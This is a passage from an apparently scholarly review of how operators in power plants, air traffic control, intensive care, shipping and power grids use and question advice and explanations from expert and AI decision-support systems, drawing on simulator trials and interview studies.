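An operator facing a failure in a power plant has less time to question an advisory system than a doctor had to question MYCIN. Researchers at the University of Valenciennes in France worked on this problem from the 1980s. *Cooperation between Humans and Machines* (Lemoine, Debernard and colleagues, 1996) sets out the group's scheme. In vertical cooperation, which covers all advisory systems, the operator is responsible for the whole process and can call on a system for advice.

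In vertical cooperation, the system can either guide operators towards a solution they find themselves or propose a complete one. Guidance keeps operators' knowledge in use and adds to it, but the system's reasoning has to stay in step with theirs, and the process takes too long for an emergency. A complete solution suits emergencies, when stress or time pressure may stop the operator from finding one. Lemoine Pacaux (1998), in *Coopération Hommes-Machines dans les procédés complexes*, calls the first form active, where the person and the system build the decision step by step, and the second passive, where the person only decides whether to use the result.

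Lemoine and colleagues argue that a system that proposes solutions needs an interface for dialogue and justification, because an operator who took no part in the reasoning may well reject the result. The interface should let the operator quickly find out whether a mistake is their own or the system's, and what caused it. This aim is more demanding than persuasion, because it includes the possibility that the system is at fault.

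Taborin and Millot (1989) built a graphical interface of this kind for a real-time expert system in a simulated power plant. *A Process Method for the Design of "Intelligent" Man-Machine Interfaces* (Kolski, Tendjaoui and Millot, 1992) describes the interface's successor, the Decisional Module of Imagery, which chooses what to display in the same way. Lemoine and colleagues mention the 1989 interface without giving any results, and the group's 1992 and 1993 papers on the successor don't report testing the original with operators either.

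The simulated plant has a sodium circuit that carries heat from the core and a water circuit that drives a turbine. When something fails, the system recommends an action. An operator who agrees can act at once, while one who is undecided can ask for a "surface" justification, a diagram of the plant marked with the variables involved. If the operator is still undecided, a "deep" justification plots up to three variables over time. The module selects them by Taborin's criteria: first the variables connected with the recommended action, then those that change as a result, then any others affected.

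Each variable gets three curves, which show its history up to the system's last prediction, the course the system predicted, and what has happened since. The operator can check the advice by comparing the last two. Suppose the system recommends reducing a flow because it predicts that a temperature will reach the alarm level in eight minutes. The advice looks sounder if the temperature has since risen as predicted, but the operator has good reason to doubt it if the temperature has stayed level for the four minutes since the prediction. MYCIN's trace offered no comparable test. The curves test only the prediction, however, and the recommended action could still be the wrong remedy for a real fault.

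The module also uses a severity score to determine when to show advice. The score adds 0, 5 or 10 points for the threat to safety, 0 to 2 for lost production and 0 to 2 for urgency. A fault that leaves the plant safe but poses a serious and urgent threat to production scores 4 out of 14, which counts as abnormal. Under one pair of rules, when an abnormal situation scores 1 to 4, a novice gets advice automatically and an expert gets it only on request. A European project described by CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, also fitted advice and explanation to the operator's skill, and tried this with end users on simulators of a power station and a cement works.

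Kolski, Le Strugeon and Tendjaoui (1993), in *Implementation of AI Techniques for "Intelligent" Interface Development*, held back some advice to prevent "blind trust", in which operators wait for the system's plan and carry it out unchecked. Such operators may eventually be unable to make their own plan if the system fails. The module therefore leaves the operator to work on mild faults and proposes solutions for serious ones, which combines the two principles of vertical cooperation.

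The 1993 paper reports a trial with one person and four failures, each lasting three minutes:

| Failure | Severity | What the module displayed |
|---|---|---|
| First | Low | Alarm and a graph of possible causes, with the action plan held back |
| Second | Quite high | Alarm, action plan and graph of possible causes |
| Third | Rose suddenly | Action plan |
| Fourth | Severe situation predicted | Alarm, action plan and deep justification |

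During the first failure the person searched for the cause, and during the second they relied on the action plan. The trial was a technical check that the module displayed what it should, and how well it served operators was still to be evaluated. The paper describes no wrong advice, so the trial can't show whether the justifications help operators tell whether they or the system is wrong.

The third failure also fits poorly with the group's own argument that justifications are needed because conflicts arise in emergencies. When the situation suddenly got worse, the module showed only the plan. This may be sensible, because curves take time to read. One message from the system listed the variable to lower, the control to use, and the 159 seconds left to act.

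### Sharing out the tasks

The Valenciennes group also tried to prevent such conflicts by dividing the work. In horizontal cooperation, the system is connected directly to the controls and carries out some tasks itself, so it is no longer purely advisory. The operator decides who does what in the explicit mode, and a computer decides in the implicit mode.

The group tested both modes in air traffic control on the SPECTRA simulator. Controllers worked with SAINTEX, an expert system designed for night traffic, when aircraft fly straight across a sector. It could detect conflicts by projecting flight paths forward, but could resolve only those between two aircraft in level flight, by turning one of them. The display marked these conflicts in a particular colour and showed SAINTEX's proposed turn and its deadline. In explicit mode, controllers kept every conflict unless they handed it over. In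 implicit mode, the computer gave conflicts to SAINTEX when the estimated workload got too high, and controllers couldn't take them back.

Millot and Vanderhaegen's *Toward Cooperative and Human Error-Tolerant Systems* reports results from 15 controllers, nine of them experts, who dealt with 54 conflicts over three experiments.

| | No help | Explicit mode | Implicit mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts detected | 89% | 97% | 97% |
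| Detected conflicts handled correctly | 83% | 88% | 95% |
| Conflicts both detected and handled correctly | 73% | 85% | 92% |

The share of conflicts missed or mishandled fell from 27% to 8%, but some of that improvement may have come from practice. Lemoine Pacaux reports that the controllers always worked without help first, then in explicit mode and finally in implicit mode. The percentages also aren't directly comparable, because Millot and Vanderhaegen calculate detection from the conflicts assigned to the controller, and in the last two conditions SAINTEX had taken some of the simplest ones.

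Both groups of controllers preferred the mode in which they did worse. The certified controllers left fewer conflicts unresolved in implicit mode and recognised that it was more effective, but they preferred explicit mode because they were legally responsible for errors and wanted control over SAINTEX. The less experienced participants did better in explicit mode but preferred implicit mode because it spared them from allocating conflicts.

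Disagreements continued after the work was divided. Lemoine Pacaux distinguishes disagreements over who should handle a task from disagreements over how to handle it. A second version of SPECTRA addressed the first kind by having the planning controller, who prepares incoming traffic for the radar controller, allocate the tasks. In one condition, a planning tool called PLAF proposed the allocation and a third screen showed the justification. The screen plotted the next 30 minutes of traffic by height and time, with red lines between aircraft in conflict and a shaded zone wherever the radar controller would be overloaded. It showed controllers why a conflict had gone to SAINTEX, but not why the turn SAINTEX chose was a good solution.

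Lemoine and colleagues tried the new version with three pairs of controllers and about 60 aircraft an hour. The radar controllers delegated a third of the traffic to SAINTEX and kept checking what it did. Only one radar controller in three took the time to look at PLAF's screen, which was so dense that it seemed hard to read. Two in three planning controllers used it. The controllers also noted that SAINTEX did not account for weather, military zones, aircraft breakdowns or pilots' behaviour. The planning controllers wanted to be able to change the timing and method of its solutions.

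So the controllers still had to check the system's work, and they still had knowledge it lacked. A later system, AMANDA, was meant to bring controller and system closer together. Millot and Vanderhaegen describe a shared display of the problems to be solved, and a system that took the controller's strategies into account when it calculated precise instructions for the aircraft. This could reduce disagreements about method, because the solution starts from the controller's approach.

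### Which explanation people accept

Clancey's experience suggested that users would find justifications more useful than traces. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, examined this question in a laboratory study in which 20 practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated expert system. The system provided a trace, a justification and an explanation of strategy. For example, if it warned that a company had set aside too little to cover customers' unpaid bills, the trace might list the figures and the rule applied. The justification might explain why a rising share of overdue bills predicts losses, and the explanation of strategy might say why the system examined unpaid bills before stock.

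Explanations made the system's conclusions more acceptable to the auditors, and justification was the type of explanation that changed their attitudes the most. Darlington cites similar evidence from CAPSULE, a system that advised general practitioners on prescribing. Its advice seemed more convincing when it came with an explanation.

Ye and Johnson measured acceptance, but not whether the auditors accepted the right conclusions and rejected the wrong ones. Suppose a justification makes the operator from the theory section 10 percentage points more likely to accept any advice, right or wrong. That operator is right 80% of the time, with a RAIR of 0.8 and an RSR of 0.7, which the justification changes to 0.9 and 0.6. If the system is right 90% of the time, correct decisions rise from 920 to 930 per thousand. If it is right only 70% of the time, they fall from 840 to 830. Measured by acceptance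 alone, the justification would look equally successful in both cases.

Ye and Johnson expect their findings to apply in other fields where decisions are consequential, rest on judgement and are hard to verify. A justification that persuades whether or not it is correct is especially risky in those fields, because the user is unlikely to discover an error. Nuclear operators and controllers are sometimes in a better position, since an instrument reading or a colleague can contradict the system within minutes.

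### Commenting on the operator's own plan

In a critiquing system, the operator first enters a diagnosis or plan. The program then compares it with its own knowledge or solution and comments on the differences. If the controller from the first section entered the turn alone, the program might comment that A would pass C at the same height and only four miles away.

Members of the MYCIN project built two early examples. Greg Cooper's NESTOR criticised doctors' diagnoses of disorders of calcium metabolism. Curt Langlotz adapted ONCOCIN, a system that advised on cancer treatment, to criticise a doctor's treatment plan. As *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* notes, ONCOCIN then had to explain the basis of any disagreement. Langlotz's method, hierarchical plan analysis, controlled how the program compared the doctor's plan with its own and guided its explanation. Comparing the plans level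 by level can keep the criticism short. If the doctor and the program have chosen different drugs, for instance, the program doesn't need to comment separately on every dose that follows from that choice.

Under this arrangement, a contrastive explanation can address the operator's actual alternative instead of a guessed one. Operators also don't have to read explanations of advice they already agree with. Because the operator commits to a decision first, researchers can calculate RAIR and RSR from the record.

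Critiquing suits emergencies less well because the operator needs a plan and the time to enter it. The Valenciennes group recommended complete solutions for emergencies because operators under stress may have no plan. Because it relies on the operator's plan, critiquing is closer to the principle of guiding operators to their own solutions.

It also makes the absence of criticism a signal that the operator has to interpret. If the operator is right 80% of the time, the program is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, they agree in 740 of every 1,000 cases and are right in 720 of those. An operator who gets no criticism can therefore be 97% sure of the plan. If the operator's and program's errors have a correlation of 0.3, the figure drops to 93%.

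If the case lies outside the program's knowledge, the lack of criticism is no evidence that the plan is right, and the operator is still only 80% likely to be right. A program that shows nothing both when it has checked the plan and has no objection and when it can't check the plan would encourage false confidence. It would be safer to display a different message for each. The program can also make the opposite mistake and criticise a correct plan because its knowledge is incomplete. The operator has at least worked out reasons for the plan before seeing the criticism, and can weigh them against it.

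The project's history describes how NESTOR and the new version of ONCOCIN worked, but gives no figures on whether doctors made better decisions with them.

### Assistants for power-grid operators

Designers of recent assistants for power grids have returned to vertical cooperation. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) work at RTE, which operates France's high-voltage grid. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, they argue that existing supervision tools can't keep up with the growing information, uncertainty and coordination that operators must handle as the energy supply changes. They call for rethinking the whole interface between operators and machines.

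RTE then joined CAB, a project to design one assistant for several kinds of operator. *Combining User Centered Design and System Engineering* (Amokrane-Ferka, Rousseaux and colleagues, 2024) describes the designers' workshops with people who supervise power grids, railways and telecommunications networks or fly business jets. The designers first had to agree on vocabulary. A problem that needs the operator's attention was called a "constraint" at RTE, an "incident" on the railways and a "failure" in the cockpit. The designers chose "event" for CAB.

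In the grid version, an event might be a power line about to be overloaded. The operator can look at the event, ask for recommendations, compare them, and apply one or propose a different solution. The comparison is partly a contrastive explanation because it shows the options side by side. But it covers only the options the system produced, which may not include the operator's own plan.

CAB keeps several ideas from Valenciennes. The operator makes the decision, and the assistant estimates the operator's workload, now from physiological signals. But the Decisional Module of Imagery displayed its plan automatically once a situation became serious, whereas CAB makes recommendations only when the operator asks. Waiting to be asked should protect operators from the "blind trust" that Kolski and colleagues feared, but an operator who is confident in a wrong plan has little reason to ask.

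Explanation is a smaller part of this design than it was of the earlier systems. Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues list explanations among the kinds of help the assistant provides, alongside recommendations and event classification, but none of CAB's ten modules is specifically for justifying a recommendation. One module answers operators' questions from a structured store of knowledge, while a separate one uses machine learning to produce the recommendations. A learned model generally has no hand-written rules to translate into English, so the designers can't simply reuse MYCIN's WHY. They would need another way to connect the answers to what produced the recommendation.

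CAB is also meant to learn from operators. One module identifies and saves new knowledge, and another uses further training to improve the recommendations. Recording why an operator rejected advice could help with this. For instance, an operator might reject a solution because a substation is under repair and can't take the extra load. If the assistant recorded only the rejection, it might learn to avoid a solution that is normally sound.

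The designers planned twelve scenarios, including anticipating events and managing several at once, but by 2024 they had focused on managing a single event. Operators had reviewed the scenarios and mock-ups in the workshops, confirming some ideas and correcting others. The final prototype was still under development, and the next step was to evaluate it with operators.

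## Interviews: when operators say they want an explanation

According to *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, designers of explanation displays for air traffic control have mostly assumed that controllers want explanations. For that paper, Katherine Fennedy and colleagues asked eight licensed controllers whether they wanted them, and for what purpose. The controllers came from four countries and averaged 7.8 years' experience, and three were instructors.

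In online sessions of two to three and a half hours, they imagined running a busy sector at peak traffic. An AI system detects a conflict and advises turning one aircraft and changing the height of another. The researchers went through 11 goals that a controller might have in this situation. For each goal, they asked whether the controller would accept the advice and whether they would need an explanation. These are the answers for nine of the goals:

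| Goal | Did the eight controllers want an explanation? |
|---|---|
| Write a report afterwards | All eight did |
| Explain the decision to a supervisor | Seven did |
| Learn from the system | Six did |
| Understand why two similar conflicts got different advice | Six did |
| Resolve a disagreement with the system | Half did; the rest didn't or were undecided |
| Improve the advice by modifying it | Half did; the rest didn't or were undecided |
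| Balance several objectives | Half did; the rest didn't or were undecided |
| Decide whether to trust an unfamiliar system | One did, two wanted it on request, five didn't |
| Act on advice they already agree with | One wanted it on request, seven didn't |

The other two goals were checking that the advice was safe and finding out whether the system was biased, for instance towards higher aircraft. Controllers strongly wanted explanations for both.

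The controllers ranked the goals at the top of the table as least important. Of all 11 goals, safety came first, with a median rank of 1.5, while reports and briefing a supervisor came last, at 9.25 and 9.5. With only eight controllers, the differences in ranking were not statistically significant overall. But reports are written after the aircraft are safely apart, and two controllers liked the idea that the AI could word a report to protect them. A system could handle reports and briefings well without ever helping a controller spot wrong advice.

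### Half want help with a disagreement

In the disagreement scenario, the controller believes that a turn alone would be enough, much as in the example of aircraft A, B and C. More controllers said they would reject the advice than accept it. Those who would reject it trusted their own skills, thought the advice inefficient or worried about the length of the radio message.

Fennedy and colleagues group the comments on explanations with those on modifying advice and balancing objectives. Some controllers saw no use for an explanation once they had decided. One said they mostly didn't need an explanation after rejecting advice, and another said they could already see the problem with the advice because they were improving on it. Others thought an explanation could completely change their decision, since the system calculates quickly and might have detected something they had missed.

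The first attitude makes sense if the controller has information the system lacks, such as that C is already climbing. But a controller who has overlooked C will feel just as sure that the turn is enough, and will skip the explanation for the same reason. The operator from the theory section with a RAIR of 0.8 and an RSR of 0.7 rejects the 90% accurate system's advice 92 times in 1,000 decisions, 36 of them mistakenly. If the operator never reads an explanation after deciding to reject, even a perfect explanation can't correct any of those 36 mistakes.

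Mistakes like these are easy to miss. A controller who wrongly rejects the descent may notice C two minutes later, issue a second instruction and remember the episode as ordinary work. They never learn that the system was right, so they have no reason to read the next explanation. In an interview, this controller would say only that they don't need explanations.

Distrust may also make explanations less useful. Five controllers saw no need for explanations from a system they doubted, and one of them said that distrust would make any explanation suspect. If that view is common, explanations will be least useful to the operators most likely to reject correct advice. The interviews can't show how common it is. They also can't show whether any of the eight controllers relied too little on the system, because the scenario didn't specify whether the turn alone was safe.

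### Buttons, previews and playback

For live traffic, the controllers wanted brief explanations they could switch on and off. One suggested a "Why?" button that would show a short text or highlight the relevant aircraft on the radar screen. Another wanted to click on the advice and preview the outcome of accepting it. A third said keywords would be enough, such as a message that A on one heading is clear of B on another. One preferred text or pictures to audio, which is easy to mishear.

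These forms would help to different degrees with the turn and descent. The keyword message would confirm that the turn separates A from B, which the controller already knows, but would not mention C. The preview would look safe whether or not the descent was necessary, so the controller would also need a preview of the turn alone. Highlighting C would probably help most, because it shows the reason for the descent and would prompt a controller who had just told C to climb to question the advice. But the button and the preview, like CAB's recommendations to grid operators, help only those who ask for them.

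After the event, controllers wanted more detail, with pictures of the traffic at the time or explanations built into the radar playback. Two of the eight said explanations for learning or for comparing similar conflicts mattered more afterwards than during live work. One of them said live work leaves no room for creativity, because colleagues need to predict what a controller will do.

All eight controllers said that explanations had been very important in their own training. Instructors pause the simulator, point at the screen, watch how the trainee reacts, and go over the session afterwards. Fennedy and colleagues recommend building a similar dialogue into AI systems, and note that six of the eight controllers already used tools such as ChatGPT. Such dialogue seems to suit training, where some trainees hold back questions for fear of looking foolish. The case for using it in live work is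 weaker, because nobody can pause the traffic and the controllers mostly asked for buttons and keywords.

### Intensive care

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who work in Australian intensive care. The interviewees looked at a prototype that predicts a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead and lists the three factors that contributed most to the prediction. Like the controllers, seven of the 14 wanted explanations to be simple, short and optional. Ten wanted trends in measurements such as breathing rate instead of routine facts. A senior nurse pointed out that staff already know a long stay raises the risk of complications. Six wanted to know how certain the prediction was or whether it might be biased.

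Rahman and colleagues report that senior clinicians would look at explanations mainly when the output differed from what they expected. In this they resemble the controllers who wanted help with disagreements. One reason may be that they have more time and can check the output more easily. A nurse said she would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was poor, and then work out what was going on with the patient. Following a false alert leads to an unnecessary examination, whereas a controller who follows wrong advice has already moved an aircraft.

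The clinicians also saw explanations from two methods for the same correct alert. For one patient, none of the factors the second method listed matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm. Most clinicians weren't troubled by such differences as long as the alert was right. But 12 of the 14 said they trusted a system more when it agreed with their own thinking. If so, clinicians could place too much trust in an explanation that matches their own mistaken view of a patient.

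Some clinicians don't ask for explanations. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study on computer readings of electrocardiograms, most said they had no particular need to know how an algorithm reached its decision if high accuracy was guaranteed. They also said that emergencies leave no time to think about a computer's reasoning. This is reasonable if the system is far more accurate than the clinician, but a few interviewees wanted explanations to learn the algorithm's weaknesses.

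### Choosing a treatment or reading a recording

Clinicians deciding on a treatment ask more often for what Toulmin called backing. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), 13 participants wanted justifications from the clinical literature and ten needed to know which clinical features the AI used. Clinicians in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) wanted treatment plans compared using evidence from identifiable studies, relevant groups of patients or similar cases. A treatment recommendation is harder to check than an alert, because examining the patient can't show which of two treatments will work better. Evidence from earlier patients may be the best available substitute for that examination.

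Developers can misjudge what clinicians want. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a team building a system to estimate an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from recordings. The team assumed that clinicians wanted to know about the system's inner workings. To find out what clinicians would ask, the team first showed them a prediction without an explanation, and found that they wanted something to compare with their own judgement. After watching clinicians disagree about one infant, the developers proposed marking the parts of the recording that the system rated as riskier, so that clinicians could rewatch them and decide for themselves. This would make the advice easier to check, as Fok and Weld recommend.

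### Ships and power grids

Ship's officers, like controllers, must prevent collisions. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) reports a survey of 66 seafarers and nautical students, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. The participants judged possible collisions from chart images, then saw the same images with an assistant's decision and scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it. Most disagreed that they had changed their plans after seeing the assistant, but they had little reason to change because the assistant was always right and their own answers generally were too. In their comments, they worried that junior officers would stop thinking for themselves and that the assistant would add distractions and alarms to the bridge.

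*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) tested a contrastive explanation with people supervising an automatic collision-avoidance system. They generally liked having an alternative manoeuvre to compare with the proposed one, and one participant said the comparison had helped them accept the proposal. Some also commented on how the system chose the alternative.

Power-grid operators at TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany, have already used such a system at work. The system, GridOptions, suggests several ways to prevent overloaded lines, with evidence for and against each. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) covers all eight senior operators who used it. They were divided on how much transparency they needed, and their trust averaged 69 out of 100. Operators sometimes skipped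 the diagram of the exact switching actions because they already knew them, much as the controllers saw no need for explanations of their own reasoning.

In a later study of the same control room, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, listened to operators think aloud. Their decisions depended on how much time they had and how uncertain the forecast was:

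| When the overload is expected | Operator's situation | What the system should help with |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Little time, little uncertainty | Finding one plan quickly |
| Later the same day | Some of both | Comparing the costs and risks of several plans |
| The next day | Plenty of time, high uncertainty | Exploring different forecasts before committing to a plan |

The last column is the researchers' proposal. For an urgent overload, they suggest that the operator tell the system which region to search and give it less than five minutes. Setting such limits lets operators use their own knowledge, for instance by ruling out a substation under repair, and they may then disagree less with the system's advice.

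Across these settings, people want short explanations while they work, and experienced people want less detail about what they already know. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), which draws on interviews about AI in various workplaces, reports the same pattern. Experts wanted brief signals that quickly supported or challenged their judgement, and an explanation that slowed them down could still lack detail that a trainee needed. Experts may also need more detail when they face an unfamiliar problem.

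### Wanting an explanation and deciding better with one

Interviews are good at revealing what designers overlooked, such as the need to fit advice into a radio message. They are much less reliable for estimating how many operators hold a view. Even if the eight controllers had been a random sample, a finding that half wanted help with a disagreement would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from 16% to 84%. Volunteers for a study about AI may also be more interested in AI than their colleagues are.

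Operators' answers also depend on how researchers ask. Mević and Krivić (2026), in *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*, interviewed four engineers at the chipmaker Infineon for about 15 minutes each, and all four called explanations essential. The interviewers asked, among other things, whether they would like to know how AI systems make decisions. It is easy to say yes when the interviewer doesn't mention the time or attention an explanation takes. When Fennedy and colleagues asked about particular goals, demand among the same eight people ranged from unanimous to almost none, depending on the goal.

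Most of the people interviewed were also imagining a system they had never used. A controller who says an explanation could change their decision may be right, but the new decision could be worse. Fennedy and colleagues cite two earlier tests of prototypes in which controllers preferred the version with no explanation, so people can answer differently when they try a display than when they imagine one.

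The biggest gap is that the seafarers, intensive care staff and grid operators saw only good advice. They could say whether an explanation was clear or welcome, but nobody could find out whether it would have helped them catch an error. Rahman and colleagues recommend studying cases in which a system's plausible prediction conflicts with what clinicians expect. Such a study would have to include both right and wrong predictions to measure how often clinicians reject the right ones and accept the wrong ones.

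## Simulator experiments with air traffic controllers and plant operators

In simulator studies, researchers can observe how operators use advice instead of asking them in interviews how they expect to use it. They reproduce the operator's screen, connect it to simulated air traffic or a plant model, and introduce a problem at a chosen moment, such as two aircraft converging at the same altitude. The advice appears while the problem is developing. The software logs whether and how quickly the operator accepts it, and what they do if they don't.

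Simulators let researchers test trained operators, who have their own habits and preferences and lose time whenever they stop to read. The operators can often modify the advice instead of only accepting or rejecting it. Laboratory tasks such as telling real hotel reviews from fake ones reproduce few of these conditions. Unlike live traffic, a simulator can also present the same conflict again with a different display.

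Few operators have time to take part in these experiments. Most air traffic conflicts also have several safe solutions, so it is hard to say whether the controller or the system was right. The SPECTRA trials could at least count the conflicts that controllers missed or mishandled, but later experiments have mostly counted how often operators accepted the system's advice.

### Controllers' own solutions in disguise

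Conformance is how closely a system's solution matches the one the operator would have chosen. The European project MUFASA tested whether controllers would accept advice that conformed perfectly. No program could imitate an individual controller that well, so the researchers used recordings.

*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the experiment, in which 16 controllers from Shannon in Ireland resolved conflicts by hand in the first week. In the fourth week they met the same conflicts again, this time with recommendations to change heading, speed or both, which they believed came from an automated adviser. Half of the recommendations replayed the controller's own solution. The rest came from a colleague who had solved the same conflict safely but differently, for instance by turning the other aircraft. To disguise the replays, the researchers rotated the traffic on the screen and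 renamed the points where aircraft entered and left. The controllers said afterwards that they hadn't recognised their own solutions.

| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Time taken to accept | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Time taken to reject | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

The amount of traffic affected acceptance as much as conformance did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. Westin suspects that they stopped fully evaluating the advice under time pressure. If so, controllers could be accepting a system's advice in heavy traffic simply because they have no time to object.

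In some runs the system waited for approval, and in others it carried out its recommendation after 15 seconds unless the controller vetoed it. The researchers detected no difference between the two.

### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

The controllers rejected 64 of the 256 replays. They may have been prejudiced against advice from a machine. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) tested three other possible explanations on 14 Swedish controllers, nine of whom were trainees.

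To test for prejudice, five experienced controllers were told that some of the advice came from a human controller and some from automation. They accepted 19 of 20 recommendations, which left almost no rejections to compare between the two sources. In a questionnaire, they rated the supposedly human solutions as slightly safer and closer to what they would have done, although the solutions were identical. They may have had a mild preference for human advice, but it did not affect what they accepted. Some also admitted to accepting advice they disagreed with.

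Another possibility was that the display had hidden the reasons for the advice. The nine trainees used two versions, one showing the safe headings at the aircraft's current speed and the other showing every safe combination of heading and speed. They said the fuller version made it much easier to understand why the system suggested a solution, but they accepted advice just as often with either version. They accepted 14 of 18 recommendations in their own style and 12 of 18 in a colleague's.

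The third possibility was that controllers don't always solve a conflict the same way. All 14 met the same right-angle conflict four times. Ten were fully consistent by at least one of the researchers' four definitions, and everyone was consistent at least three times out of four. But the results varied a good deal by definition. Seven controllers always steered their chosen aircraft behind the other, while only three always turned the same aircraft to the right.

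Inconsistency could account for all the rejections. A controller who prefers a different solution one time in four might reject a quarter of the replays without any prejudice. Westin and colleagues think this is possible, but their experiment did not establish the cause. One hint is that controllers in the original experiment took longer to respond to a colleague's unfamiliar solution than to their own, although Westin had expected them to dismiss it faster. Some of the replays may have been early attempts that the controllers had since learned to avoid.

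### Personalised advice in Italy and Sweden

The MAHALO project, which ran its simulations in Italy and Sweden, tried to model controllers' preferences because a recording can't be used to advise on a new conflict. It also varied how much the display revealed about the advice. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues, 2022) reports that the project recruited 34 controllers and analysed data from 32, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. The project's guidelines, in *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), give the total as 35.

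Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later they supervised a system that handled routine traffic and recommended a new heading whenever it found a conflict. Its advice came from one of three models. The personal model followed the controller's own habits, the group model followed those of the controllers as a whole, and the optimised model was designed to keep aircraft apart with the smallest detour, regardless of preferences. The researchers had too little data to train the personal models by machine learning, so they built them from patterns in each controller's earlier solutions.

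The system presented its advice in one of three ways. The first display drew a line along the recommended heading, the second added a solution-space diagram, and the third added a text explanation to both.

Suppose aircraft A is flying north towards a crossing with B. When the controller selects A, a diagram appears around it, showing heading as direction and speed as distance from the centre. Red zones mark the combinations that would bring A too close to B. If the red covers headings from 350 to 20 degrees at A's current speed, the controller can see that the recommended heading of 35 degrees is safe, and that 25 degrees would be too. The text also gives the system's target separation, such as seven miles.

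Controllers could accept the advice, adjust the heading slightly, turn the aircraft the other way, or change its altitude. Controllers in Sweden could also reject the advice and move the other aircraft. Each controller faced two conflicts nine times, once for each combination of model and display.

| | Italy, conflict A | Italy, conflict B | Sweden, conflict A | Sweden, conflict B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
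| Advice generally accepted unchanged | Optimised | No clear difference | Personal | Personal and group |
| Highest agreement ratings | Optimised | Depended on the display | Personal and optimised | Personal and group |
| Advice that seemed hardest to understand | No clear difference | No clear difference | Group | Optimised |
| Response time | No clear difference | No clear difference | Faster for personal than group | No clear difference |

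Conformance had main effects on several measures, but the favoured model varied between conflicts. Transparency had no significant main effect on any measure, and if anything controllers responded slightly less well when the display showed more information. The tests for acceptance and understanding compared all nine combinations at once, so they can't show how much of the difference came from conformance alone.

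The optimised model did well in Italy partly because it differed from the one used in Sweden. The Italian version gave its advice 20 seconds into the run and recommended turns of about 15 degrees, with a target separation of six to eight miles. The Swedish version waited more than 90 seconds and had a target separation of about ten and a half miles. The personal models were also unreliable, since most controllers had varied their solutions in the first session. In conflict A in Italy, controllers rated the optimised advice as more like their own solution than the supposedly personal advice. They accepted the advice that actually resembled their own approach, whichever model it came from.

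### Why more transparency did not help

One reading of these results is that matching advice to a controller's usual practice matters more than explaining it. To examine this, Westin and colleagues split the controllers into two halves by how close their usual separation between aircraft was to the optimised model's target. In Italy's conflict B, with the fullest display, the median controller in the closer half left the advised separation unchanged, while the median controller in the other half changed it by 2.57 miles.

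Across the conflicts, more information tended to maintain or improve the closer half's response and worsen the other half's. These opposite effects would partly cancel out in the average. For example, a text stating that A will pass seven miles from B reassures a controller who prefers seven miles and puts off one who prefers ten. On this reading, transparency worked as it should, because it let controllers see whether the advice suited them. Westin and colleagues therefore argue that an explanation should support an informed decision, even if that means less acceptance. But each half contained only seven or nine people, and the researchers made many comparisons, so the pattern needs to be tested in a new study.

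**The conflicts may also have been too easy**. Each involved two aircraft at the same height, and the controllers averaged 21 years' experience in Italy and 16.5 in Sweden. They had also seen both conflicts six times in the first session. In Sweden, the middle half of the ratings for understanding personal advice was already between 5 and 6 out of 6 with the simplest display, so explanations had little room to improve understanding. The experiment included nothing like aircraft C in the earlier example, which a controller might overlook and an explanation might point out.

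The explanations may also have covered the wrong thing. The diagram shows which headings are safe, and the text gives the intended separation, but neither explains why the system recommends its solution over the controller's. Westin and colleagues name explaining this as the next step for such systems.

The last two readings follow from the study's design and severely limit the result. MAHALO shows that experienced controllers gain little from seeing the geometry of a simple conflict, but it did not test contrastive explanations of difficult conflicts. With samples of 18 and 14 controllers, it could also have missed a modest effect.

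### Acceptance without correctness

Neither MUFASA nor MAHALO was designed to measure over-reliance. In MUFASA, the colleague's solutions were safe, so controllers made no error by rejecting them and gained no accuracy by accepting a replay.

Conformance can even lower accuracy, because a system that solves problems the way the operator does also makes the operator's mistakes. The operator from the theory section, for example, is right 80% of the time and has a RAIR of 0.8 and an RSR of 0.7.

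| Per 1,000 decisions | Independent system, right 90% of the time | Perfect copy of the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that match the advice | 908 | 1,000 |
| Correct final decisions | 920 | 800 |

The copy wins complete acceptance and adds nothing. It may do harm by seeming to confirm the operator's mistakes.

Westin warns that personalised systems can influence trust and acceptance regardless of how well they perform. He also argues that conformance may be useful mainly when a system is new, since people can't learn what a system does well if they refuse to use it. Westin and colleagues suggest starting with advice close to the controller's own style and moving gradually towards better solutions. This might lead controllers to accept improvements they would otherwise have refused, but it might also get them into the habit of approving advice before the advice changes.

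The case for conformance is stronger when several solutions are equally safe. A controller must monitor the solution after accepting it and repair it if a pilot turns late, which is probably easier with a familiar manoeuvre. Matching the controller's usual manoeuvre therefore makes a solution better in these cases, but not when that manoeuvre would bring A too close to C.

### A bare solution, a heat map and a storyboard

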